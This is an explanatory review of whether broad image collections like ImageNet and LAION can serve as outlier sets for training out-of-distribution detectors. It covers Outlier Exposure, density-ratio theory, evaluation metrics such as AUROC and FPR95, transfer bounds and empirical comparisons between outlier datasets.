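# Can ImageNet or LAION stand in for all natural images when training detectors of unfamiliar inputs?

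## What it means for a dataset to stand in for all natural images

Out-of-distribution detection is the task of recognising that an input differs in kind from the data a machine-learning system was trained on. The problem is easiest to see in a system with a narrow job, such as labelling every pixel of a road scene. Cityscapes, a widely used collection of street photographs taken from a driver's point of view in German cities, has 2,975 annotated images for training such a model. The model predicts one of 19 classes for each pixel, including car, person, wall, building and road, but none of the classes covers animals. If a deer appears in an image, the model still assigns each of the deer's pixels to one of the 19 classes, and it would do the same to every pixel of a photograph of a living room.

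Images of the kind a system learned to handle are called familiar, or in-distribution, and those it should flag are called unfamiliar, or out-of-distribution. *Discriminative Out-of-Distribution Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (Bevandić, Šegvić and colleagues, 2018) lists animals, water and road works among the things that real roads contain but Cityscapes has no label for. WildDash, a benchmark of difficult driving images, deliberately includes indoor photographs in its test set. Known things can also appear in arrangements that the training images lack, such as a pedestrian lying on the ground or a crashed car, or look different because the weather, the camera or the country has changed. Researchers call the arrival of a new kind of thing a semantic shift, and a change in how known things look a covariate shift.

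The road-scene model is a closed-set classifier, which means that its designers fix the list of possible answers before training and don't include "none of these". For each pixel, the network computes one raw score per class. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total, so that the 19 results add up to one and look like probabilities. These results depend only on the differences between the scores. If one class scores 6 and the other 18 score 0, softmax gives the leading class about 96%. It gives the leading class the same percentage if that class scores −4 and the others −10, even though every class fits badly.

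Ordinary training doesn't constrain a model's output for an unfamiliar image, such as one of a deer. The training loss depends only on familiar images, and it falls as the model puts more probability on their correct labels. In practice, the output for unfamiliar images is often confident. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) noted this in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* when they set out to fix the problem, and Shen, Fang and colleagues (2026) still start from the same overconfidence in *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection*. Uncertainty isn't a reliable sign of unfamiliarity either. Bevandić and colleagues point out that a segmentation model is unsure along the border between two ordinary objects, in dark or distant parts of a scene, and wherever the labels are ambiguous (a fence or a wall?), so a rule that flagged every uncertain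 pixel would flag many pixels of these kinds.

A detector is a model, or an addition to a model, that scores how familiar each image is and flags those that score below a threshold. The designer may have a person look at flagged images or have the system switch to a more cautious mode. The simplest detector uses the classifier's highest softmax probability as the score, which has the weakness just described. Another approach is to show the model examples of unfamiliar images during training. Someone has to choose these examples, which are called the outlier set.

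### The claim and three ways to read it

Choosing examples of unfamiliar inputs is difficult because they are defined only by not belonging to the familiar class. The familiar class has a training set, but no one can list in advance everything else a camera could record. Bevandić and colleagues, who train a separate two-class model to tell road scenes from other images, write that the outlier class should ideally contain patches "from all possible natural images", which they equate with the entire diversity of the visual world. They concede that no public dataset meets this requirement and propose the 1,000-class subset of ImageNet as "the next-best solution". This is the stand-in claim, that a broad image dataset can serve as a sample of all natural images when it supplies the unfamiliar examples.

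Their brief justification for using ImageNet is that it had already proved useful in many experiments on knowledge transfer, where a network first learns from ImageNet and then adapts to another task. Those experiments are good evidence that networks learn widely useful features from the collection, but not that it covers much of the visual world. They infer the second from the first without acknowledging the difference.

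Hendrycks and colleagues require less of the dataset. Their method, Outlier Exposure, trains a classifier on its normal task while also pushing its predictions on a set of outlier images towards equal probability for every class. They assume that the outliers a system will meet in use are unknown, and they keep the outlier set disjoint from the test images. They want the outlier set to be large, realistic and diverse, but it need not contain the things that will later appear, because they expect the model to learn "effective heuristics" that carry over to outliers it has never seen. For instance, they train a detector on photographs of house numbers, with natural images as the outliers, and then test whether it flags emojis.

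Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022) later describe the same practice in stronger terms in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, characterising the outlier set in Outlier Exposure as a proxy for the distribution of all natural images. A distribution specifies how often each kind of content occurs, as well as which kinds occur. The literature therefore contains at least three claims under one description, and evidence for one can easily be mistaken for evidence for another.

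On the *coverage* reading, the outlier set contains every kind of image that the system will meet. It can't contain every individual image, because a colour image of only 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible settings, which makes roughly 10 to the power 7,398 possible images. Bitterwolf and colleagues give a formal version of coverage. The probability that an image is familiar is defined only where the familiar images or the outlier set give that image some probability, so they recommend an outlier distribution whose support (the set of images it could produce) is the whole space of inputs. Uniform random noise meets this condition, since it could in principle produce any picture, but they argue that learning to separate photographs from noise gives little useful information about photographs of other things. Useful coverage therefore requires each kind of image to appear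 often enough for a model to learn from it.

On the *proportion* reading, the dataset must also contain the various kinds of image at realistic frequencies. This is a much stronger claim, and it is not entirely clear what would make it true. The frequencies differ greatly between a car's camera, a hospital scanner and a photo-sharing site, and "all natural images" does not specify which of these to match. A dataset with realistic frequencies for one source could therefore be badly unrepresentative of another.

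The *teaching* reading drops both requirements. The outlier set need only be good enough for a model to learn a rule that also works on images the set lacks. A set with no deer would be enough if a model trained with sofas, teapots and beaches as outliers also learned to flag deer. Hendrycks and colleagues assert this reading. It is the least strict of the three about what the dataset contains, but it relies more on the model, because the learned rule has to work on images unlike its examples.

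Different observations count against each reading. A missing kind of image weakens the coverage claim, and lopsided frequencies weaken the proportion claim even if nothing is missing. Neither refutes the teaching claim, which fails only if detectors do badly on unfamiliar images unlike anything in the outlier set. A good score on test images that resemble the outlier set is therefore weak evidence for the teaching claim. Hendrycks and colleagues keep the outlier and test sets disjoint, so the sets share no photographs, but their images may still show the same kinds of things.

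### The datasets

ImageNet's builders aimed to illustrate most English nouns. They started from WordNet, a database that groups English words into sets of synonyms, one set per concept, and arranges the sets in a hierarchy. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) reports that the full collection holds 14,197,122 images under 21,841 of these concepts. For each concept, the builders queried several image search engines with its synonyms. They also added words from broader concepts ("whippet dog" as well as "whippet") and translated the queries into Chinese, Spanish, Dutch, Italian and other languages. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, then voted on whether each picture showed the concept. In a check of 80 concepts, 99.7% of the labels were right.

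Some papers call this full collection ImageNet-21K and others ImageNet-22K, but Ridnik, Ben-Baruch and colleagues make clear in *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) that they are the same set. Some of its classes have between one and ten images while others have thousands, so Ridnik and colleagues dropped every class with fewer than 500. This removed nearly half the classes but only 13% of the images. The resulting set, ImageNet-21K-P, has 12,358,688 images in 11,221 classes. Shen and colleagues were still using it as their outlier set in November 2026.

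Bevandić and colleagues chose ImageNet-1K, the subset of ImageNet also known as ILSVRC after the annual competition that used it. It has 1,281,167 training images in 1,000 classes, none of which contains another. *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) reports that the training images came from search engines including Google, MSN, Yahoo and Flickr, whereas the 50,000 validation images came almost entirely from Flickr. The organisers' choices matter for the proportion reading. Each class has between 732 and 1,300 training images, so common and rare things get roughly equal weight. Because the organisers wanted to test fine distinctions, 120 of the classes are dog breeds, and about one picture in eight shows a dog.

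80 Million Tiny Images was for years the usual outlier set for experiments on small pictures. Its makers collected 80 million colour images of 32 by 32 pixels by entering English nouns into image search engines. Nobody checked the results by hand, and *Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012) calls the labels very unreliable. Unreliable labels matter less here because an outlier set needs no labels beyond "not familiar". A subtler problem is that CIFAR-10, the ten-class set of 60,000 images that most of these experiments treat as familiar, is a cleaned-up subset of Tiny Images, so the familiar images and the outliers share an origin. The makers withdrew Tiny Images after critics found offensive pictures in it.

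Bitterwolf and colleagues instead used OpenImages, a public dataset from 2017 originally meant for training models to attach several labels to one picture. They judged that it was large, varied in subject and made up mainly of natural images, and that it did not raise the same ethical objections. They found that Tiny Images still worked somewhat better when CIFAR was the familiar set, and suggested this was because the two datasets share an origin.

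LAION, named after the German non-profit that assembled it, is far larger than ImageNet. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built *LAION-5B* by extracting images from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, along with their alt-text, the short description a page supplies for readers who cannot see the picture. They then scored each pair with CLIP, a model that measures how well an image and a text match, and discarded the poor matches. This removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion. The earlier *LAION-400M* (2021) used a similar procedure with a slightly stricter cut-off and has 413 million samples. In August 2024 LAION (2024) released Re-LAION-5B, from which it had removed known links to suspected child sexual abuse material. This version has about 5.5 billion pairs, according to *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models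 (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025).

LAION has hundreds of times as many images as ImageNet, so it seems likely to cover natural images better, but it includes only pictures that someone put on a public web page with a description that CLIP scored as a good match. Most of what a car's camera records is never published this way. LAION also contains many images that are not natural in any ordinary sense, such as product shots and graphic designers' colour palettes.

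### Measuring a detector

Nearly every experiment reports two numbers, one of which is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unfamiliar image gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen familiar one, with ties counting as half. Suppose two unfamiliar images have suspicion scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three familiar ones have 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Five of the six possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 83%. Random guessing gives 50%. AUROC depends only on how the scores rank the images, so it doesn't require choosing a threshold.

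FPR95 is an error rate measured at a fixed threshold, but researchers use the label for two different measures. Hendrycks and colleagues set the threshold so that the detector flags 95% of the unfamiliar images, and report the share of familiar images that it wrongly flags. Shen and colleagues set it so that the detector accepts 95% of the familiar images, and report the share of unfamiliar images that it wrongly accepts. The second convention dates back at least to *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which treats familiar images as the positive class. Lower is better under both conventions.

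The two versions of FPR95 can give very different values for the same detector. Suppose 90% of the unfamiliar images are easy and always get a more suspicious score than any familiar image, while the other 10% resemble familiar images so closely that their scores have the same distribution. To catch 95% of the unfamiliar images, the detector must catch half of the hard ones, and a threshold that low also flags half of the familiar images. FPR95 as Hendrycks and colleagues define it is therefore 50%. If the threshold is instead set to accept 95% of the familiar images, the detector also accepts 95% of the hard unfamiliar images and none of the easy ones, so FPR95 in the other sense is 9.5%. The AUROC is 95% in both cases. FPR95 figures from different papers can therefore be compared only after checking which version each paper uses.

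Neither AUROC nor FPR95 reflects how rare unfamiliar images are, which may matter more than anything else in practice. Suppose a system processes 10,000 images, 10 of them unfamiliar, and its detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar images but also flags 10% of the familiar ones. On average, it flags 9.5 of the 10 unfamiliar images and 999 of the 9,990 familiar ones, so fewer than one flag in a hundred is correct. With a camera that takes ten pictures a second, that is about one false alarm every second.

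Researchers test detectors under much easier conditions. Hendrycks and colleagues use one unfamiliar image for every five familiar ones, and at that ratio about two thirds of the same detector's flags would be correct. They also report the area under the precision-recall curve, which does depend on the ratio, but they compute it at one to five as well. If one image in a thousand were unfamiliar, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of familiar images, while still catching 95% of unfamiliar ones, for half of its flags to be correct.

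## Theory: what a detector learns from a broad outlier set

In its simplest form, a detector that learns from an outlier set learns to tell which of two collections an image came from. Bitterwolf and colleagues work out what the best possible model of this kind would compute. From their result, we can work out which properties of the outlier set matter, at least for a model that has learned perfectly.

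### The optimal detector

Let p(x|i) be the probability of drawing image x from the familiar images, and p(x|o) the probability of drawing it from the outlier set. (If pixel values are continuous these are densities, but the argument is the same.) Let p(i) be the share of training images that are familiar and p(o) the remaining share. The model outputs a number q between 0 and 1, its estimate of the probability that x is familiar. The standard loss is −log q if x came from the familiar images and −log(1 − q) if it came from the outlier set, so the expected loss at x is

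−p(i)p(x|i) log q − p(o)p(x|o) log(1 − q).

Setting the derivative with respect to q to zero gives the value of q with the lowest loss:

p(i|x) = p(i)p(x|i) / [p(i)p(x|i) + p(o)p(x|o)].

By Bayes' rule, the best detector outputs the true probability that an image came from the familiar collection, given the mix of images in training.

Dividing the top and bottom by p(i)p(x|o) turns the formula into r / (r + λ), where r is the density ratio p(x|i)/p(x|o) and λ is p(o)/p(i). This increases with r whatever the value of λ, so the optimal detector ranks images by their density ratio. The share of outliers in training therefore doesn't affect the optimal detector's AUROC. This is useful because researchers usually give the two collections similar weight in training, although unfamiliar images may be very rare in use.

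The table applies the formula to an invented case with five kinds of image and equal weights.

| Kind of image | Share of familiar images | Share of outlier set | Density ratio | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| City streets | 0.60 | 0.01 | 60 | 0.98 |
| Motorways | 0.35 | 0.04 | 8.75 | 0.90 |
| Car parks | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Rooms, food, pets and so on | 0 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Deer on a road at night | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined |

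City streets score highest because they are sixty times as common among the familiar images as in the outlier set. Car parks are familiar too, but they score only 0.50 because they are equally common in both. Rooms, food and pets score 0, and would still score 0 if they made up 0.9% of the outlier set instead of 90%. If a kind of image never occurs among the familiar ones, the ideal detector will score it 0 as long as the outlier set includes some examples, however few.

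Frequencies do matter where the collections overlap. Suppose another broad collection had 20% city streets, 1% motorways and 0.1% car parks. The ratios would be 3, 35 and 50, which reverses the order of the three familiar kinds. Two collections that both cover everything can therefore lead to different optimal detectors. The harm is small in this example, since all three kinds still rank above rooms and pets. It could be larger if the system had to flag something that also occasionally appears among the familiar images.

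The outlier set may contain some familiar images, as ImageNet does when the detector is trained on street scenes. If a fraction ε of the outlier set has the same distribution as the familiar images, p(x|i), and the rest has distribution q(x), the density ratio becomes 1 / [ε + (1 − ε)q(x)/p(x|i)]. This ratio still rises whenever p(x|i)/q(x) rises, so the ranking stays the same. However, the ratio cannot exceed 1/ε, which is 100 if one outlier in a hundred is really a familiar image. The argument fails if the familiar images in the outlier set are all of one kind, because that kind then scores too low.

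The deer in the last row are the clearest example of the coverage problem. Both terms of the expected loss are zero for such an image, whatever q is, so training does not favor any score over another. A real network will still produce a score by extrapolating from its training images. It may respond mainly to the animal and score the image like a picture of a pet, or mainly to the tarmac and headlights and score it like a street. The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) points out that no finite training procedure can guarantee detection of all outliers without some restriction on what outliers can be. The teaching reading of the stand-in claim is about this extrapolation, so a theorem about the optimal detector can't confirm it.

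### Why modelling the familiar images alone fails

Bitterwolf and colleagues show that modelling p(x|i) alone and flagging images to which the model assigns low density amounts to choosing uniform noise as the outlier set. Uniform noise, in which every pixel setting is equally likely, has the same density at every image, so the density ratio against noise is p(x|i) times a constant. A perfect model of the familiar images therefore ranks images exactly as a perfect detector of noise would.

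Telling photographs from noise is so easy that when Bitterwolf and colleagues trained a network to separate CIFAR-10 from noise, its loss fell almost to zero within the first few passes through the data. The network then separated CIFAR-10 from fresh noise perfectly, but its average AUROC on seven other kinds of unfamiliar image was 46%, slightly worse than guessing. Noise almost never produces anything like a photograph, so training did not constrain the network's output on photographs of other things. PixelCNN++, a model trained on CIFAR-10 to estimate p(x|i) directly, averaged 57% on the same seven. On house numbers (the SVHN dataset) it scored 7%, meaning it nearly always assigned a higher probability to a house number than to a CIFAR-10 image.

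Schirrmeister, Ball and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Anomaly Detection with Deep Invertible Networks*, explain this odd result. They study Glow, a network that assigns a probability to every image, and find that this probability depends mostly on features common to all photographs. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, for example, especially in smooth pictures such as house numbers. A crude score computed only from the difference between each pixel and its neighbours had a rank correlation above 0.83 with Glow's probabilities. Glow networks trained separately on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, house numbers and Tiny Images put images in nearly the same order, with correlations above 0.96, so what each network had learned about its particular subject hardly affected the order.

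They correct for this by dividing out what all photographs have in common. They train one Glow network on the familiar images and another on Tiny Images, which they treat as an approximation to the distribution of natural images, and score each input by the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. This is the density ratio again, with the numerator and denominator estimated separately. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, this score raised AUROC from 8.8% to 93.9% against house numbers, but only from 51.7% to 66.8% against CIFAR-100, which has 100 other classes of everyday things. With the two CIFAR sets swapped, AUROC rose from 49.2% to 52.8%, still close to guessing.

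House numbers differ from CIFAR-10 in ways that the familiar model's probability doesn't show on its own, but the ratio of the two models' probabilities does. CIFAR-100 pictures differ mainly in which object they show, and the ratio captures little about objects because both models mostly represent texture and smoothness. The broad dataset was only part of the limit. When Schirrmeister and colleagues also trained the familiar model to give Tiny Images low probability, AUROC against CIFAR-100 reached 84.5%. Training a model on the difference directly seems to work much better than subtracting two large log-probabilities that are each slightly wrong.

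The result depends heavily on the architecture and training data of the model in the denominator. When Schirrmeister and colleagues kept Glow for the familiar images but used PixelCNN++ to model Tiny Images, AUROC against house numbers was only 16.6%, because the two architectures have different biases that no longer cancel. They also tested the method on brain scans, with one type of magnetic resonance image as familiar and three others as unfamiliar. The model of the familiar type alone scored 53.3%. Dividing by the Tiny Images model raised this to 68.3%, so a broad collection of web pictures helped even here. Dividing by a model of all four scan types gave 78.3%, which suggests that a relevant outlier set can be better than a broad one. However, the comparison favours the scans, since that model was trained on the same types the detector had to flag.

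### How the classifier's confidence enters the score

Most systems also need to classify the familiar images, and this changes what the detector computes. One design adds an extra class to the classifier and trains it to put every outlier there. Bitterwolf and colleagues identify two natural scores for this model. The first, s1, is one minus the probability of the extra class, which at the optimum is simply p(i|x). The second, s2, is the highest probability of any familiar class. If p(y|x,i) is the probability of class y given that the image is familiar, then

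s2 = p(i|x) × max p(y|x,i).

Outlier Exposure has no extra class, and its target for an outlier is 1/K for each of the K classes. Where an image could have come from either collection, the best prediction is the average of this target and the true class probabilities, weighted by how likely each source is:

p(i|x)p(y|x,i) + [1 − p(i|x)]/K.

Taking the highest class probability as the score, as Outlier Exposure does, and rearranging gives

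s3 = p(i|x) × [max p(y|x,i) − 1/K] + 1/K.

The method therefore combines the density ratio with the classifier's certainty about which familiar class the image belongs to. Suppose there are 10 classes. One image has p(i|x) = 0.9 and a leading-class probability of 0.4, while another has p(i|x) = 0.6 and a leading-class probability of 0.95. The first image is more familiar according to s1, by 0.9 to 0.6, but the second is more familiar according to s3, where the first gets 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.37 and the second gets 0.6 × 0.85 + 0.1 = 0.61.

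The mixture can lose information. Bitterwolf and colleagues imagine a classifier that identifies the issuing country of one-euro coins from photographs, with poker chips as the outliers. When a photograph shows the side of the coin that is the same in every country, the best prediction is equal probability for every country, which is also the target for a poker chip. The two therefore get the same s3 score, although a two-class model would easily separate coins from chips. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) objects more generally that a model trained with Outlier Exposure still has only the familiar classes as possible answers, and uncertainty about which of them an image belongs to isn't the same as evidence that it belongs to none.

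In practice the choice of formula makes little difference. Bitterwolf and colleagues averaged their results over five combinations of datasets, setting each threshold to accept 95% of familiar images. An ordinary classifier wrongly accepted 61% of unfamiliar images. Outlier Exposure, the extra class, and a classifier that shares a network with a two-class model each accepted between 18% and 20%. The classifier's confidence becomes important, however, when the test images are unlike the outlier set.

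### Swapping one broad set for another

OpenImages and Tiny Images are both large, varied photograph collections. If each were a good sample of all natural images, a detector trained on one should do about as well on test images from the other. Bitterwolf and colleagues provide this comparison, with CIFAR-10 as the familiar set and the threshold again set to accept 95% of familiar images. The table shows how often their detectors wrongly accepted unfamiliar images. The last two rows use simpler augmentation, meaning fewer random alterations of the training pictures.

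| Training | OpenImages | Tiny Images | CIFAR-100 | House numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, no outlier set | 63.7% | 53.4% | 60.4% | 47.9% |
| Outlier Exposure with OpenImages | 3.5% | 42.3% | 54.1% | 9.6% |
| Two-class model only, with OpenImages | 0.0% | 65.8% | 83.8% | 6.2% |
| Classifier, no outlier set, simpler augmentation | 66.4% | 60.5% | 62.9% | 48.3% |
| Outlier Exposure with Tiny Images, simpler augmentation | 27.1% | 6.0% | 26.1% | 2.0% |

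A detector trained by Outlier Exposure with OpenImages rejects nearly all new OpenImages pictures, but it still accepts 42% of Tiny Images and 54% of CIFAR-100 as familiar. These figures are only 11 and 6 points lower than with no outliers. Both varied by about half a point over five training runs, so the gap isn't an accident of one run. When CIFAR-100 is the familiar set, the detector accepts 1.3% of OpenImages and 77.4% of Tiny Images. The second figure is the same for an ordinary classifier trained without the nearly nine million varied OpenImages photographs.

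The two-class model is the most direct attempt to learn the density ratio. The share of OpenImages test pictures it accepts is zero to two decimal places, but on Tiny Images and CIFAR-100 it does worse than a classifier trained without outliers. Outlier Exposure is less affected because its score includes the classifier's confidence, which depends less directly on the outlier set. Both methods do well on house numbers, which look nothing like CIFAR-10.

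Perfect separation should arouse suspicion. OpenImages surely contains cars, dogs and birds, which are CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector of unfamiliar subjects should accept some of its pictures. A model that rejects them all must be using something other than the subject. It might be using the framing, since CIFAR-10 objects tend to fill the picture, or some trace of how the pictures were made. Bitterwolf and colleagues ran into the second problem. OpenImages photographs have to be shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels to match CIFAR. When the shrinking method differed from the one used for CIFAR, the two-class model reached 100% accuracy in training but learned nothing that carried over to other test sets. They removed this difference, but subtler ones may remain.

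The shared origin of CIFAR and Tiny Images complicates the comparison in two ways. Tiny Images must contain many more pictures of CIFAR-10's subjects, taken from the same search engines and reduced in the same way. Bitterwolf and colleagues removed the CIFAR pictures themselves, but a different photograph of a cat still counts as unfamiliar, so some of the 42% are arguably not mistakes. The shared origin also makes Tiny Images better for training, because a model can't separate it from CIFAR by format and has to use the content. This probably explains why Outlier Exposure transfers far better from Tiny Images to OpenImages, where it cuts errors from 66% to 27%, than in the other direction. The 26% that training with Tiny Images achieves on CIFAR-100 is less impressive than it looks, because CIFAR-100 also came from Tiny Images.

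Even with these allowances, the results are evidence against the idea that any large, varied collection will do. At least one of the two is a poor sample of natural images for this purpose, and the detector's score on held-out pictures from its own outlier set doesn't reveal this. Breadth still matters, however. When Bitterwolf and colleagues used house numbers as the outlier set, the detector flagged practically every new house number but accepted 66% of OpenImages, 56% of Tiny Images and 61% of CIFAR-100, which was barely better than with no outliers.

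They also ran one test with ImageNet pictures at ordinary photograph size. The familiar set was nine broad groups of animals from ImageNet-1K, and the outlier set was all the remaining classes. Outlier Exposure wrongly accepted 7% of held-out pictures from the outlier classes and well under 1% of pictures from separate collections of aircraft and cars. It accepted 21% of flower pictures, compared with 60% for an ordinary classifier. ImageNet-1K has many vehicle classes and very few flower classes, so uneven coverage would explain the difference, although the experiment doesn't isolate that cause.

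### The gap between training outliers and real ones

In use, unfamiliar images come from a third distribution, which is neither the familiar images nor the outlier set. Wang, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, put a bound on what this costs. They define the real risk as the loss on familiar images plus α times the loss on the outliers that the system will actually meet, where α sets how much the outliers count. For a model trained on n familiar images and m auxiliary outliers, they show that with high probability

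real risk ≤ lowest achievable training risk + αLW + terms that shrink like 1/√n and 1/√m.

W is the Wasserstein distance between the auxiliary and the real outliers. If we picture each distribution as a heap of sand, W is the smallest average distance the sand must travel to turn one heap into the other. L limits how fast the loss can change as an image changes. Using four times as many outliers of the same kind halves the last term but doesn't change W. On this account, going from ImageNet to the much larger LAION helps mainly if LAION's contents are closer to what the system will encounter.

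Wang and colleagues can't measure W, since the real outliers are unknown. Their method instead looks for the worst distribution of outliers within a distance ρ of the auxiliary set and trains on that, which replaces W in the bound with W − ρ, or with zero if ρ is larger than W. This raises the training risk, because the model has to handle harder outliers. In the practical version, they take the network's internal features for each outlier, shift them in the direction that most increases the loss, and train on the result.

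This cut the share of unfamiliar images wrongly accepted from 43.1% to 29.7%, averaged over five test sets, with Tiny Images as the outlier set and CIFAR-100 as the familiar one. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar set, the share fell from 4.7% to 2.7%. On the harder test of CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, it fell from 29.4% to 25.5%, but AUROC rose only from 94.2% to 94.3%. These gains fit the theory but don't test it closely, because the theorem concerns distances between images, while the algorithm moves features inside a network.

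A small W guarantees good detection if the training risk is low, but a large W doesn't imply bad detection. Kalan and Kpotufe (2023), in *Tight Rates in Supervised Outlier Transfer Learning*, therefore ask instead whether both kinds of outlier lead to the same best rule. The best rule is the one that misses the smallest share of outliers while wrongly flagging no more than a fixed share of familiar inputs.

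Their simplest example uses bell curves along a line, each with a standard deviation of 1. The familiar inputs centre on 0 and the training outliers on 2. If the detector may flag 5% of familiar inputs, the best rule is to flag everything above about 1.64. The same rule is best for real outliers centred on 10 and catches practically all of them, though they are far from the training outliers. Real outliers centred on −2 are only half as far from the training outliers, but the rule misses more than 99.9% of them. The rule is best for real outliers that lie on the same side of the familiar inputs as the training outliers, however far apart the two sets of outliers are. This is the theory's most favourable result for the stand-in claim, because it shows that an outlier set needn't resemble the outliers that come later.

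The result depends on an assumption about the detector. Kalan and Kpotufe note that if some region contains real outliers but no training outliers, a rule that flags the whole region and a rule that accepts it can be equally good in training. They avoid this problem by considering only rules that flag everything outside the support of the familiar images. This restriction would handle the deer correctly, but ordinary training doesn't impose it on a neural network.

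Sample size matters as well. In another example from Kalan and Kpotufe, the best rule flags everything between 0 and 1. Real outliers are spread evenly over that interval, while training outliers cluster towards 1, away from the familiar inputs. An exponent ρ (unrelated to the distance ρ above) sets how strongly they cluster. A rule that flags only inputs above t misses a share t of the real outliers but a share t to the power ρ of the training outliers. With ρ = 4 and t = 0.3, it misses 30% of the real outliers and under 1% of the training ones, so the mistake is hard to detect in training. Kalan and Kpotufe prove that in the worst case the error shrinks no faster than the number of training outliers to the power −1/(2ρ). Halving it then takes four times as many outliers when ρ is 1 and 256 times as many when ρ is 4. A huge collection with few pictures close to the familiar ones may therefore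 be much less useful than its size would lead one to expect.

*Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (2023) drops the usual assumption that the outlier set already covers the border of the familiar region, and pushes the available outliers towards that border during training. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection with Diversification (Provably)* (2024) proves that a more semantically diverse outlier set lowers an upper bound on the detector's error. This supports choosing broad sets, although lowering the bound improves the guarantee without necessarily improving the detector.

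More recent theory has mostly clarified what auxiliary outliers can't do. *Transfer Neyman-Pearson Algorithm for Outlier Detection* (Kalan, Neugut and Kpotufe, 2025) extends the earlier analysis to the smooth loss functions used in practice. Its guarantee contains a term Δ, roughly the extra loss on real outliers from using the rule that is best for the auxiliary ones. Additional auxiliary outliers don't reduce Δ, so improving the guarantee beyond that point requires examples of the real outliers. The paper's algorithm finds the rules that do nearly as well as possible on a few real outliers, then chooses the one among them that does best on the auxiliary outliers. In tests on heavy rainfall and loan defaults, where past cases exist, it ignored auxiliary data that didn't help.

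All of these results for fixed false-alarm rates assume that the distribution of familiar images stays the same between training and use. That assumption fails when a car crosses a border or drives into snow. *Neyman-Pearson Classification under Both Null and Alternative Distributions Shift* (2025) lets the distributions of both familiar images and outliers change. A threshold set to flag 5% of the old familiar images may flag far more of the new ones, so the method has to control false alarms and missed outliers together. *Generalized Few-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) instead measures the shift between training and test data through the outputs of a general-purpose model. Its bound stays small on hard cases only if that model already generalises well to them, so the guarantee depends less on the outlier set and more on what the general model learned earlier.

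The premise of Outlier Exposure has not changed. *AP-OOD* (2026), which applies the approach to text, still describes a large and diverse auxiliary set as a stand-in, because outliers that fully represent later ones are hard to find. This also makes Δ hard to estimate, because estimating it requires a sample of the real outliers.

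## Arguments for and against detection being easier than recognition

Nobody can sample in advance the outliers that a system will encounter, so the case for a broad outlier set depends on the idea that noticing an unfamiliar thing takes less knowledge than recognising it. If recognition means naming everything in any photograph, detection can't be harder, because a system that could do this could also detect unfamiliar images by checking whether each name was on its list of known classes. But recognition can also mean closed-set recognition, or choosing among a fixed list of known classes, which is a much smaller task. A model can do it perfectly using only the differences between those classes, and it is far from obvious that detection is easier than that.

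### Why detection might be easier

Bevandić, Krešo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Dense open-set recognition based on training with noisy negative images* that a model often can't give an outlier its correct class, because that class isn't among the possible answers, but that it only needs to flag the outlier. The outlier set therefore needs no class labels, so it can be very large. Training can also tolerate some familiar content labelled as outliers. ImageNet contains cabs and streetcars, and many of its backgrounds contain buildings and vegetation, all of which are familiar in road scenes. Bevandić and colleagues put roughly equal numbers of road and ImageNet images in each training batch, so that for each road class the correctly labelled pixels far outnumber the mislabelled ones.

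This shows that training data for detection are easy to obtain, but not that detection itself is easy. A question with two possible answers can be harder than one with many. For example, deciding whether a large number is prime is harder than naming its last digit.

Rejecting an image also seems to take less evidence than accepting it. A sofa can show that a picture isn't an ordinary street scene, but no single object can show that everything in it is familiar. A detector can also combine weak cues. Suppose it has ten independent cues, each present in 20% of unfamiliar images and 1% of familiar ones, and flags any image with at least one of them. It catches 89% of unfamiliar images and wrongly flags about 10% of familiar ones. Each cue has to be very rare among familiar images because the false alarms add up too.

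The cues must also be signs of unfamiliarity in general, but a detector trained on examples may learn something narrower. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, tested this by fitting detectors to the internal features of trained classifiers. Under the usual protocol, they fitted a detector with half of an unfamiliar dataset and tested it on the other half. Under the hold-out protocol, they set aside one unfamiliar dataset for testing and fitted the detector with the others. The table gives the average AUROC, with ImageNet-1K or CIFAR-100 as the familiar set.

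| Detector | ImageNet, usual | ImageNet, held out | CIFAR-100, usual | CIFAR-100, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed formula, no outliers | 89.1% | 89.1% | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| Linear rule on 13 summary measurements | 92.1% | 90.2% | 85.2% | 80.4% |
| Linear rule on all features | 98.9% | 91.7% | 94.5% | 74.7% |

With all the features available, the detector looks almost perfect under the usual protocol. Most of the gain disappears on a new dataset, and with CIFAR-100 as the familiar set the detector does worse than a formula that uses no outliers at all, because it had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. However, Lee and Kang found that the gap between the protocols shrinks as they add unfamiliar datasets to the fit, and it was still shrinking when they ran out. This is some support for using a broad outlier set, since the four datasets in each held-out ImageNet fit are far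 less varied than ImageNet or LAION would be.

A more persuasive argument is that the familiar domain is often narrow. Bevandić and colleagues assume that the familiar images come from one field, such as road driving, and that a much more diverse general-purpose dataset exists. If most other images are far from the familiar ones, the detector doesn't need a precise boundary, because many boundaries would separate the two groups. But the images must be far apart in the model's representation. Training a network only to label road scenes does little to make it represent the features that distinguish them from other images, since every training image has those features. Including outliers in training can provide the missing contrast.

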